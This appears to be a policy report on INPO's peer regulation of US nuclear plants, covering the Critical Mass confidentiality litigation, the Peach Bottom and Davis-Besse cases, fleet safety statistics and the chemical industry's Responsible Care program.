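INPO and the NRC argued on the same side in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. Jackson (1990), the trial court's second ruling in the case, set out their reasons. They argued that a notice was more valuable for explaining an event's underlying causes than for reporting its facts. Those causes often involved human error, and INPO's analysts learned about them by getting plant staff to criticize themselves and their colleagues and to speculate. Staff would do this among people in the industry, who would understand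 a guess as a guess, but they might stop if the guess could embarrass a colleague in public. Jackson compared the licensee event reports to a hospital's record of a patient's care, and INPO's notices to the discussion when other doctors review the case.

Critical Mass replied that licensee event reports were public and often revealed human error, yet the NRC accepted that they were truthful. It also argued that workers who had made mistakes had more to fear from their employers, who already received INPO's notices, than from newspaper readers. INPO answered that no source had ever been disciplined because of a notice.

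Jackson ruled for the NRC without deciding who was right about candor, which he thought nobody could settle in advance. INPO had said it would stop giving the NRC its notices if the public could get them, and would fight any order to hand them over. Jackson considered the damage to relations between INPO and the NRC reason enough to keep the notices secret.

The appeals court disagreed in 1991. Edwards pointed out that if a threat not to cooperate were enough, any company could decide what the public might see. The notices left out the names of the people interviewed, although an INPO executive had admitted that a knowledgeable reader might sometimes work them out. The officials who predicted that workers would stop talking had not produced testimony from any worker. The record did not show whether the people INPO interviewed knew who would read the results. The court sent the case back for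 evidence.

The argument from candor is plausible, but Edwards was right that after seven years of litigation its supporters had offered only their own opinion as evidence. Secrecy also hid less than Critical Mass's complaint might suggest, since Edwards found that the notices contained essentially the same objective facts as the licensee event reports. The public could not see why INPO thought an event had happened, what it had told other plants to do, or which of them had done it.

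Protecting candor is a weaker reason for hiding the recommendations than for hiding the analysis, because advice to test a certain valve every month does not reveal who forgot to test it. But anyone suing a utility could use published recommendations to show what the company had failed to do, and INPO might then recommend less. Still, people who live near a plant have a strong interest in knowing that it has put off an important recommendation for two years.

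### How the courts changed the question

The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, threw out the 1991 ruling, and on August 21, 1992, decided for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains that the court made a simpler rule for information given voluntarily, which an agency could withhold if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The court reasoned that people who volunteer information can stop, so the government's main interest is in continuing to receive it.

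INPO's notices easily passed the court's test, and the court did not have to determine whether secrecy made anyone more candid. The four dissenters objected that the new rule departed from precedent, conflicted with the Act's main purpose, disclosure, and ignored the kind of information at stake, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). One of them was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the court's first opinion in the case in 1987 and would soon join the Supreme Court. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

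The NRC could have required the notices by regulation, but the court held that this did not matter as long as the agency had not used that power. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) stressed this point in its advice to agencies. The ruling gave the NRC a reason to leave the arrangement voluntary. If it had ordered utilities to submit the notices, the stricter test would have applied, and the NRC would have had to produce the evidence that Edwards had found missing.

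The distinction lasted until 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the release up to the Supreme Court. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* records that the Court ruled for the grocers, six to three. The Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It also saw no good reason for the word to mean different things for voluntary and required information. Business information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

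INPO's notices seem to meet both conditions, given the limits on copying and the 1982 agreement. The new test also protects more than the old one, because an agency can now keep a report secret even if it required the company to submit it. This could cover an AI company's account of an incident if a federal agency had promised confidentiality.

A 2016 amendment to the Act may restore part of what the Supreme Court removed. It lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency can reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that under Exemption 4 this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. If other courts agree, a new request for INPO's notices could require the NRC to show commercial harm, which INPO did not claim in the original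 case.

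## Peach Bottom, 1987: a failing plant and pressure from its peers

From January 1985, INPO repeatedly told the two top executives of Philadelphia Electric that managers at the company's Peach Bottom plant were tolerating poor work. The executives promised improvement, but little changed. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Both executives had left by mid-April 1988, three months after INPO's president asked the company's board to hold its senior managers accountable.

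Peach Bottom had two working reactors on the Susquehanna River, near the Maryland border. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant and shared ownership with three utilities in New Jersey and Delaware. James Lee Everett was Philadelphia Electric's chairman and chief executive, and John Austin was its president. INPO's disputes with its members normally stay private, but this one is unusually well documented. Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounted it in a letter to the board dated January 11, 1988. He attached three years of grades, inspection notes and correspondence, which are now in the NRC's public files.

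### Private warnings

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom in December 1984 and gave Everett and Austin the results in January. The evaluators found a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. Managers at the plant believed their superiors might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

INPO came back in December 1985, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest possible grade. Only three of the forty-four other plants INPO had evaluated in the previous year had done as badly. The evaluators listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. At the exit meeting, the company's managers disputed the four or five items they could disprove, and the discussion dwelt on those. Pate wrote to Everett a week later that the managers were using their knowledge to defend the status quo, and that the plant would not improve until Everett personally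 acknowledged the need for change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He wrote that the objections had been meant to help INPO improve its inspections, and that the company would not rest until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

INPO later expected a plant rated 5 to shut down. In January 1986 INPO asked for better management, questioned whether the company was fulfilling its commitment to the industry, and planned another evaluation within nine months.

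A smaller team visited in April. It reported that the engineering adviser on one shift had come up behind the operator of a running reactor and kicked him behind the knee. Another time the adviser threw a pad of paper at an operator. The supervisors who saw the horseplay did not reprimand the adviser.

The company was also failing to act on many of INPO's event reports. In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, a type of mistake INPO had warned every plant about in December 1983 and again in 1984, in a report of its highest grade. The training coordinator had put the 1984 report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer had taken it off. INPO's investigator doubted that training was a major factor in the event. In late 1987 INPO found that the company had still not dealt with more than 140 event reports issued before 1986.

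In October 1986 INPO evaluated the plant again, saw some progress and raised the grade to 4. The NRC later found that night-shift operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months before the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. The practice had therefore begun by about the time of INPO's visit. The evaluators correctly identified weak supervision but did not report the sleeping. They probably had little chance of catching it on a visit that the staff knew about in advance.

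### The tip and the order

NRC inspectors worked at the plant all year, but they did not uncover the extent of the sleeping either. In *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, Gutierrez (1987), an NRC lawyer, recorded a claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector, although the story had passed through several people before it reached Gutierrez.

The agency had plenty of other evidence of trouble. Thomas Murley, head of its reactor office, described the plant's record to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988, in testimony filed with Gutierrez's memo. In June 1985 an inspector had seen an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been enticing the inspector to think he was asleep. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and the agency's senior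 official wrote to Everett. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

Six engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The company had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and once barred one from the area around the controls. The engineers told the company's managers what they had seen, and when that did not help, they told the NRC. The agency's regional office received the information on March 24, 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later the NRC gave the company thirty-six hours to shut down the one reactor still running, as the other was already down for refueling.

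The company's investigators then interviewed people who had worked on the shifts. Some described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and at least one recalled a time when everyone there was asleep. These allegations covered nearly every control room operator, though the company never wrote up its conclusions. Pate concluded that the shift superintendents had condoned the behavior. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* also distinguishes between an operator who nods off and a deliberate practice that managers tolerate.

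### The company's recovery plan

In April 1987 Everett asked INPO for help, and Pate formed a panel of one INPO executive and four senior managers from other utilities to learn the facts and advise on a recovery plan. On August 7 the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. The plan required operators to undergo psychological assessments and accept a new code of conduct, and a quality-control inspector would watch every shift. The company made few changes at headquarters.

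At the request of a special committee of the board, Pate briefed its members on August 28. He told the directors that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed and any improvements were unlikely to last. Pate had seen crews at every commercial plant of this general type in the country and thought they had much the same ability and pride in their work. He reasoned that if one plant's operators behaved far worse than the rest, the cause was the climate their managers had created.

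The company's best counterargument was its other nuclear plant, Limerick, which reported to the same headquarters and had done well. Pate replied that utilities usually staff a new plant with their strongest people, so Limerick's record was weak evidence about headquarters. INPO's earlier findings support him, because they show that managers at Peach Bottom had feared being overruled since at least 1984. Headquarters was still bypassing them after the shutdown. In July 1987 the vice president for personnel wrote directly to the employees' association about drug testing, promising not to introduce random tests. That November the FBI uncovered a drug distribution ring at the plant, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group.

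Austin flew to Atlanta in September to rebut Pate's briefing. He said an outside consultant had found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems came from the corporate organization, and that he had told Everett and Austin so weeks earlier.

The NRC had reached a similar view of the plan. On September 11, a senior official telephoned a member of the industry panel to complain that the company was blaming its operators for everything, and the panel member told the company. Three days later, Everett and Austin defended the plan before the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting. Lando Zech, the chairman, told them that the problems in corporate management were as serious as those at the plant, and that he would need to see results before allowing a restart. Austin later described the reaction as one of the necessary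 hurdles.

In October the company announced a reorganization that left most of the same managers in charge. INPO had just evaluated the plant again and lowered its grade back to 5. When INPO's team presented the findings, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

### How the letter reached the NRC

On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to Robert Harrison, the chairman of the board's special committee. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He urged the board to bring in enough senior people from outside and to hold people accountable for what had happened.

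Pate enclosed copies for every director. In a separate letter, he asked Everett to share the document with the plant's co-owners, the industry's insurer and the heads of the NRC. On January 29 the company mailed it to the NRC's regional office, with a cover letter in which it accepted full responsibility but said Pate's criticisms contained nothing substantively new.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a more dramatic account. In a footnote citing Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, Trout writes that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of the two executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. The correspondence does not support the word "leaking", because INPO asked for the disclosure in writing and the company made it. Pate's wording suggests that he may have wanted less disclosure than the company made. He asked it to "provide" copies to the insurer and the co-owners,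 but only to make one "available" to the NRC's leaders for their review. INPO preferred to let NRC staff read its evaluations without keeping them, and it was then fighting in court to keep its event notices from the public. The company sent the whole package to the NRC's document desk, and its cover letter did not ask the NRC to keep it confidential.

INPO and the NRC may also have exchanged information informally. When the trade newsletter *Inside N.R.C.* asked INPO in September 1987 whether it had shared its findings with the agency, INPO's spokeswoman would not comment. Either way, the NRC already knew that the company was badly run, because its own staff had said so in June 1986.

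### The executives leave

Austin left on February 3, 1988, after INPO's criticism became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert. Two weeks later the company put Corbin McNeill in charge of its nuclear operations. He was on loan from Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility that co-owned the plant, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). On March 7 the company announced that McNeill would stay permanently and that Everett would retire in April.

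At least one of these departures was less than a firing, since Everett would remain on the board as chairman of its executive committee, according to the press release the company sent to the NRC. Pate had criticized Philadelphia Electric for promoting too much from within, yet Everett's successor, Joseph Paquette, had worked there for thirty years and had been away for only two. Paquette did break with the company's earlier attitude by telling the NRC in April that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the agency's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

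That August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine ever, and thirty-three current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after a two-year shutdown. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including repairs, replacement power and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

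### Peer pressure and the shutdown order

Peer pressure failed before March 1987. INPO had identified the central weakness more than two years before the shutdown and had told the two people best placed to correct it. They responded with improvement programs and a change of managers, which did not stop the sleeping. INPO seems not to have tried the stronger measures it had. Pate's chronology includes no contact with the board until five months after the shutdown, and no request that the company stop running the reactors. Pate also did not mention any action by the insurer, which had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluation reports, or by other utilities' chief executives. Some of those executives may have spoken to Everett privately, but any such conversations had no visible effect.

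The NRC's milder sanctions had failed as well. Peach Bottom's owners paid $485,000 in fines between 1970 and 1987, according to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, LegiStorm's summary of a GAO report. The shutdown cost about 500 times as much. The company could easily endure fines, poor grades and stern private meetings, whether they came from the government or from INPO, but only the NRC could stop it from running the plant.

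The state of Pennsylvania added to the cost of delay. Its consumer advocate and the staff of its utility regulator objected to charging customers for the extra replacement power (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). In January 1988 the state also petitioned the NRC for formal hearings before any restart, which could have kept the plant closed longer.

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. Even without INPO's help, the NRC would probably have rejected the August plan, since its regional office had raised many questions about it before Pate briefed the directors. But Zech had only hinted that the executives might have to go, and some people in the industry were unsure whether he meant it. Pate wrote to the directors that headquarters was responsible and that somebody there should be held accountable. Both executives had left within about three months. The timing suggests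 that the letter mattered, although the directors were also losing money every month and needed the NRC's permission to restart. This fits Gunningham and Rees's view that self-regulation depends on a regulator's threat. The other utilities also provided an experienced executive who could take over the company's reactors at short notice, which the NRC could not have done.

INPO's advice was not always better than the regulator's. The company's plan included extra inspectors, advisers and review groups, some of them added to satisfy the NRC. Pate wanted the company to cut these back because he thought they would undermine the managers directly in charge. He found it ironic that the company's crisis had begun with an attempt to improve the control room by using outsiders. But those outsiders, six engineers, were for several months the only people on the night shift who tried to report what was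 happening, and they succeeded only because they could go to the NRC.

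## Davis-Besse, 2002, and the evidence on reactor safety

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the cooling water. INPO had noticed many of the management weaknesses behind the damage but had never told the plant's owner that together they were dangerous. It is the worst publicly known miss by INPO's evaluators. Even so, American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1980, and none has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but no study has measured how much.

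### A hole in the reactor's lid

The cooling water in a pressurized-water reactor contains boric acid, which helps the control rods regulate the chain reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel so that the control rods can move. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals of boric acid do little harm, but a wet solution can dissolve carbon steel quickly. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly corroded the steel at about four inches a year.

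FirstEnergy, which by then owned Davis-Besse, had shut the reactor down to refuel it and inspect the nozzles. Several were cracked. On March 5, one of them tipped sideways as the machine that had repaired it withdrew, and workers looked at the steel around it. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the 6.63-inch-thick lid to the stainless steel liner underneath. The liner had withstood the full pressure of the reactor, which it was not designed to do. Inspectors later found a second cavity, 1¾ inches deep, according to CBS News.

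The damage had built up over years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team saw evidence of corrosion going back to at least 1998. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the acid crystals on the vessel that year were so thick that workers could not see the metal. The rate of leakage had also gone up, and filters inside the containment building had to be changed repeatedly.

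If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured out through the lid. NRC staff said in 2002 that the consequences would have been no worse than those of a pipe break of the same size, an accident the NRC already required plants to analyze. That is reassuring only if the emergency cooling works. Lochbaum doubted it would, saying the NRC's own research had found that these systems would fail at 82 percent of American plants. Regulators also believed the reactor could have run safely for some months longer, according to Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*.

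A margin of a few months was small because the plant had last refueled in April 2000, and a reactor restarted in the spring of 2002 might have run for about two years before anyone looked at the lid again. Workers were inspecting and repairing the nozzles, and they examined the steel because one nozzle happened to move. GAO (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

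### The warnings before 2002

The industry and the NRC had known about this danger for roughly ten years. The French plant Bugey found a cracked nozzle in 1991. Groups of American utilities with similar reactors studied the problem and concluded that leaking acid might corrode a reactor's lid, but that workers would notice the leak long before it became dangerous. In 1993 the NRC largely agreed, without checking how well plants carried out the inspections this conclusion depended on.

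In the spring of 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, which can make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the plants at highest risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown the following spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. NIRS, an antinuclear group, pointed out that one of the agency's slides had shown the plant failing four of five safety principles. GAO found that the risk estimate behind the decision was flawed and understated the danger.

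The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the agency, the plant and the wider industry for not following up on earlier leaks, at least two of which had corroded equipment at Davis-Besse. The plant also had the 1977 event that foreshadowed Three Mile Island, and that warning went unheeded too.

Lew Myers, the chief operating officer of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, described how a promise to the NRC had lapsed. In the late 1990s the owners' groups had told the agency that plants would inspect their lids at every refueling and, if they found a cubic inch or more of boron, trace its source before restarting the reactor. Davis-Besse never wrote this into its procedures, and the owners' groups did not check. Myers told the NRC's advisory committee that neither the agency nor INPO had criticized the plant for it. He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame,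 but his account fits the task force's findings.

The NRC had graded plants by color since 2000 under a new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, and had rated Davis-Besse green, the best color, throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) considered Davis-Besse the system's worst failure. It thought the system had worked best at Palo Verde in Arizona, where repeated warnings eventually made the owner reverse a decline.

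### What INPO had noticed

George Felgate, an INPO vice president, said at a public workshop in June 2003, which the NRC transcribed, that INPO's evaluators had identified "probably more than half" of the organizational weaknesses that led to the damage. They had found that the plant did not make good use of other plants' experience, that its engineers were not rigorous enough, and that its supervisors spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. He said INPO had treated these as separate findings instead of considering them together and warning FirstEnergy's leaders that the plant was heading for a serious event, whether or not it involved the lid.

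The failure at Davis-Besse differed from the one at Peach Bottom, where executives did not act after INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. FirstEnergy's executives never received such a strong warning. Felgate said INPO had let a member down.

His estimate of "more than half" is hard to interpret because he made it knowing what had happened. Evaluators find weaknesses at every plant, and some plants with weak supervisors or careless engineers never have a corroded reactor lid. Thomas Kress, a member of the advisory committee, asked how many symptoms INPO needed to see before it judged a plant's attitude to safety inadequate. Felgate replied that this was a continuum, not a yes-or-no matter. Another member, Stephen Rosen, asked whether INPO would now accept more false alarms. Felgate listed improvements but did not say how many false alarms would be too many.

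### Penalties and repairs

Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. Repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency about inspections at the plant. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information from the NRC. As at Peach Bottom, the shutdown cost the owner far more than the penalties did.

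INPO's review made fourteen recommendations for INPO itself. INPO strengthened the division that analyzes plant data and told its evaluators to focus more on how managers led the whole organization and less on individual departments. In November 2002 it sent every plant a top-grade event report marked red, for urgent action, the first such report since 1997. According to the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003), INPO asked each utility to discuss the case with all its managers, assess its own attitude to safety, and list any odd, unexplained behavior in its equipment.

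Thomas Murley, who had run the NRC's reactor office during the Peach Bottom shutdown, thought the second request was flawed because a company with a poor attitude to safety would probably give itself a good report. Some utilities dealt with this by assessing one another. Seven of them had formed an alliance that used a common five-point scale. At the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, the assessors found that employees were willing to raise problems but that the plant had not recognized how serious some events were.

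INPO also searched its records for early signs of decline. Felgate said that plants with a serious event or a long shutdown in their past had tended to report more "significant and noteworthy" events, and that INPO was now warning plants that seemed to be running well but showed the same trend. This was a sensible use of data the NRC did not have. But INPO had found the pattern by looking back at plants already known to have failed, which did not show how well it would identify the next one. Dana Powers, another member of the committee, worried that INPO was preparing for the kind of problem that had already happened.

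In November 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which lists eight principles, including a "questioning attitude" and constant examination of safety. It cites Davis-Besse and warns plants against relying on a narrow set of performance indicators. The NRC added safety culture to its oversight process. The agency says it was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the damage.

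### The fleet's record since 1980

By the usual measures, American reactors have improved greatly. NRC charts for fiscal years 1988 to 2001 show automatic shutdowns falling from about 2.4 a year at the average plant to about 0.6. Each shutdown stresses the equipment and gives operators a chance to make a mistake, so fewer of them should mean less risk. Recovering from even a simple one also costs about $10 million, Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho.

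A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum possible output that it actually produces. The American average was about 56 percent in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and it has mostly been around 90 percent or higher since. The combined radiation dose to workers at an average reactor fell from nearly 800 person-rem in 1980 to a little over 100 by 2001. The NRC also counts significant events, those it considers most important for safety. By the late 1990s there was about one a year for every ten reactors, far fewer than in the mid-1980s.

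These figures are weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe than they seem. Murley told the workshop that shutdowns, equipment failures and worker doses are lagging indicators, which get worse only after a plant is well into its decline. The corrosion at Davis-Besse did not trip the reactor. Wrongly putting off an inspection can even raise a plant's capacity factor, because the plant keeps generating electricity. FirstEnergy concluded in its own investigation that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum that regulations required.

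The absence of another meltdown is also weaker evidence than it looks. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years when the core melted at Three Mile Island, and they have run for more than 4,000 since. If the true rate had remained one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, about ten more would have been expected, and the probability of having none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The rate today is therefore almost certainly lower than one in 400 reactor-years.

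But the risk may never have been so high. If the true rate was always one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the first 400 reactor-years was about 10 percent, and the chance of none in the next 4,000 was about 37 percent. The early meltdown would then have been bad luck, and the later record fairly ordinary. The drop in shutdowns and other frequent events is better evidence of a real change, because there were enough of them to rule out luck.

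### What else changed

INPO was one of several changes after 1979. The NRC also became stricter. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). A consulting firm hired by utilities reported in 1994 that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Utilities meant this as a complaint, but it also suggests that the NRC had a good deal of influence on how plants ran.

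Plants also bought better equipment. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalled that the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency diesel generator. Such a generator could considerably reduce the risk of an accident without changing the number of automatic shutdowns. Dozens of reactors had also started up in the 1980s, and new reactors usually shut down automatically more often until their operators have fixed the faults.

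Some of the improvement in the averages came from plants that closed. If eight reactors each shut down automatically once a year and two do so six times, the average is two. Closing the two bad reactors lowers it to one without making the others any safer. About ten American reactors closed for good between 1989 and 1998. One was the first unit at Millstone in Connecticut, where workers had often moved hot fuel out of the reactor sooner than the license allowed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) ranks Millstone and Davis-Besse as the two most egregious failures of safety culture. INPO evaluated both plants, but neither its evaluations nor the NRC's inspections prevented long periods of bad practice.

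Closures cannot explain all of the improvement, because a few bad plants could not have accounted for a national capacity factor of 56 percent. The timing does not show which change was responsible, because INPO, the stricter NRC rules and the new training all arrived within a few years of one another in response to the same accident.

### Two attempts to separate the causes

Researchers would ideally compare plants that joined INPO with similar plants that did not. They can't, because every utility with a reactor joined.

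*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a computer simulation instead. Khan modeled how information moves between INPO and the industry, then connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to see how learning from INPO affected the utility's operations. In the simulation, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety rather than efficiency.

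The thesis offers a plausible account of how sharing information could save plants more effort than it takes. A plant that learns from another's broken pump can avoid a shutdown, which leaves its staff more time to prevent the next one. But a simulation's results depend on the relationships its author builds into it. If the model assumes that plants learn from INPO's reports, it will show a benefit, and the size of that benefit will depend on how fast it assumes they learn. Khan's result therefore gives a reason to expect that INPO helps, but it doesn't measure how much INPO has helped.

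The economist Catherine Hausman used real safety records to study a different change, the deregulation of electricity. From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting the price of electricity from power plants, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to compete. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. INPO had shared this fear and in 1996 made safety during deregulation the theme of its annual conference for chief executives.

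*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In an invented example, automatic shutdowns fall from 2.0 to 1.0 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.8 to 1.2 at the others. The drop is 1.0 at the sold reactors and 0.6 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is a reduction of 0.4 shutdowns a year.

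Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. The likely reason is that an owner in a competitive market loses revenue whenever a reactor is down, while a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers. This incentive could weaken if an aging plant is barely profitable, which Hausman noted might be true of some.

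The study doesn't estimate INPO's effect. INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so the 0.6 that the method subtracts includes whatever INPO contributed to both. But the result shows that at least some of the later improvement probably had another cause. Half the fleet also moved into competitive markets, stayed in INPO, and apparently became no less safe. This undercuts a simple version of the case for INPO, that cooperation among companies that don't compete keeps reactors safe.

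### How officials and critics judge INPO

Plant performance has improved steadily since the accident. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, calls this improvement "the proof" of INPO's profound impact. But the NRC could cite the same trend as proof of its own impact, and so could the companies that bought reactors after deregulation.

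Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho in 2026 that today's high levels of safety and reliability are possible because of INPO. This carries more weight than praise from a trade group, since Nieh's agency can read INPO's evaluations and compare them with its own inspections. But the agency is planning fewer inspections, and Nieh's claim could help justify that. The NRC has also been wrong about the industry's vilgilance before. In 1993 it trusted plants to notice leaking acid, and in 2001 it let Davis-Besse keep running.

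GAO has mainly criticized the regulator. Longstreth and colleagues note that in 1997 it faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants and failing to make their owners correct known problems. This slightly strengthens the case for INPO. If the NRC was often too lenient in the 1980s and 1990s, it is less likely to have produced the whole improvement in those years. The Union of Concerned Scientists draws attention to the plants that deteriorated anyway, which the averages hide. For people living near a reactor, the worst plants matter more than the typical one. Felgate accepted this in 2003, saying that good industry statistics would not help if a single plant had a serious problem.

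Outsiders have occasionally been able to compare INPO's judgments with the government's. In December 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen reported numerous differences between INPO's evaluations and the NRC's ratings of the same plants. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio raised the matter with the NRC, whose chairman replied in detail the following April. These differences do not show whose ratings were more accurate. A researcher would need to check which set better predicted later shutdowns and serious events. INPO has decades of grades it could use for this, and it could publish the results without naming any plants.

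## Attempts to extend the model: chemicals, offshore drilling and new reactor companies

Two other American industries founded safety programs after a disaster, as the utilities had in 1979. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but companies in the program did not cut their pollution faster than companies outside it. The oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own lobbying organization after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and by 2021 most companies drilling in American waters had not joined. INPO now has trouble recruiting members too. Most of the start-ups in a federal program for new reactors had not committed to joining it by April 2026.

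### Responsible Care

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The association had much the same motive as the utilities. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

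The association required its roughly 180 member companies to follow six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, but the codes did not specify results the companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

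Most chemical companies did not join Responsible Care, so *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) could compare members with non-members. No such comparison was possible for INPO. The study used the toxic-release reports that American factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

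King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report to the government after smaller spills, because a pound of arsenic is more toxic than a pound of rubbing alcohol. A chemical with a reporting threshold of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release. If a typical paint factory with 200 workers released 50 weighted units a year and a particular one released 70, the extra 20 units, after scaling, determined that factory's score. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

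Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to join. King and Lenox thought that these companies had the most to learn from other members and the most to gain from the cover that membership provided.

Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began improving faster while members kept to their earlier pace, perhaps because the program had drawn attention to the companies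 outside it. King and Lenox also warned that members might have looked dirtier at first because they reported their releases more carefully.

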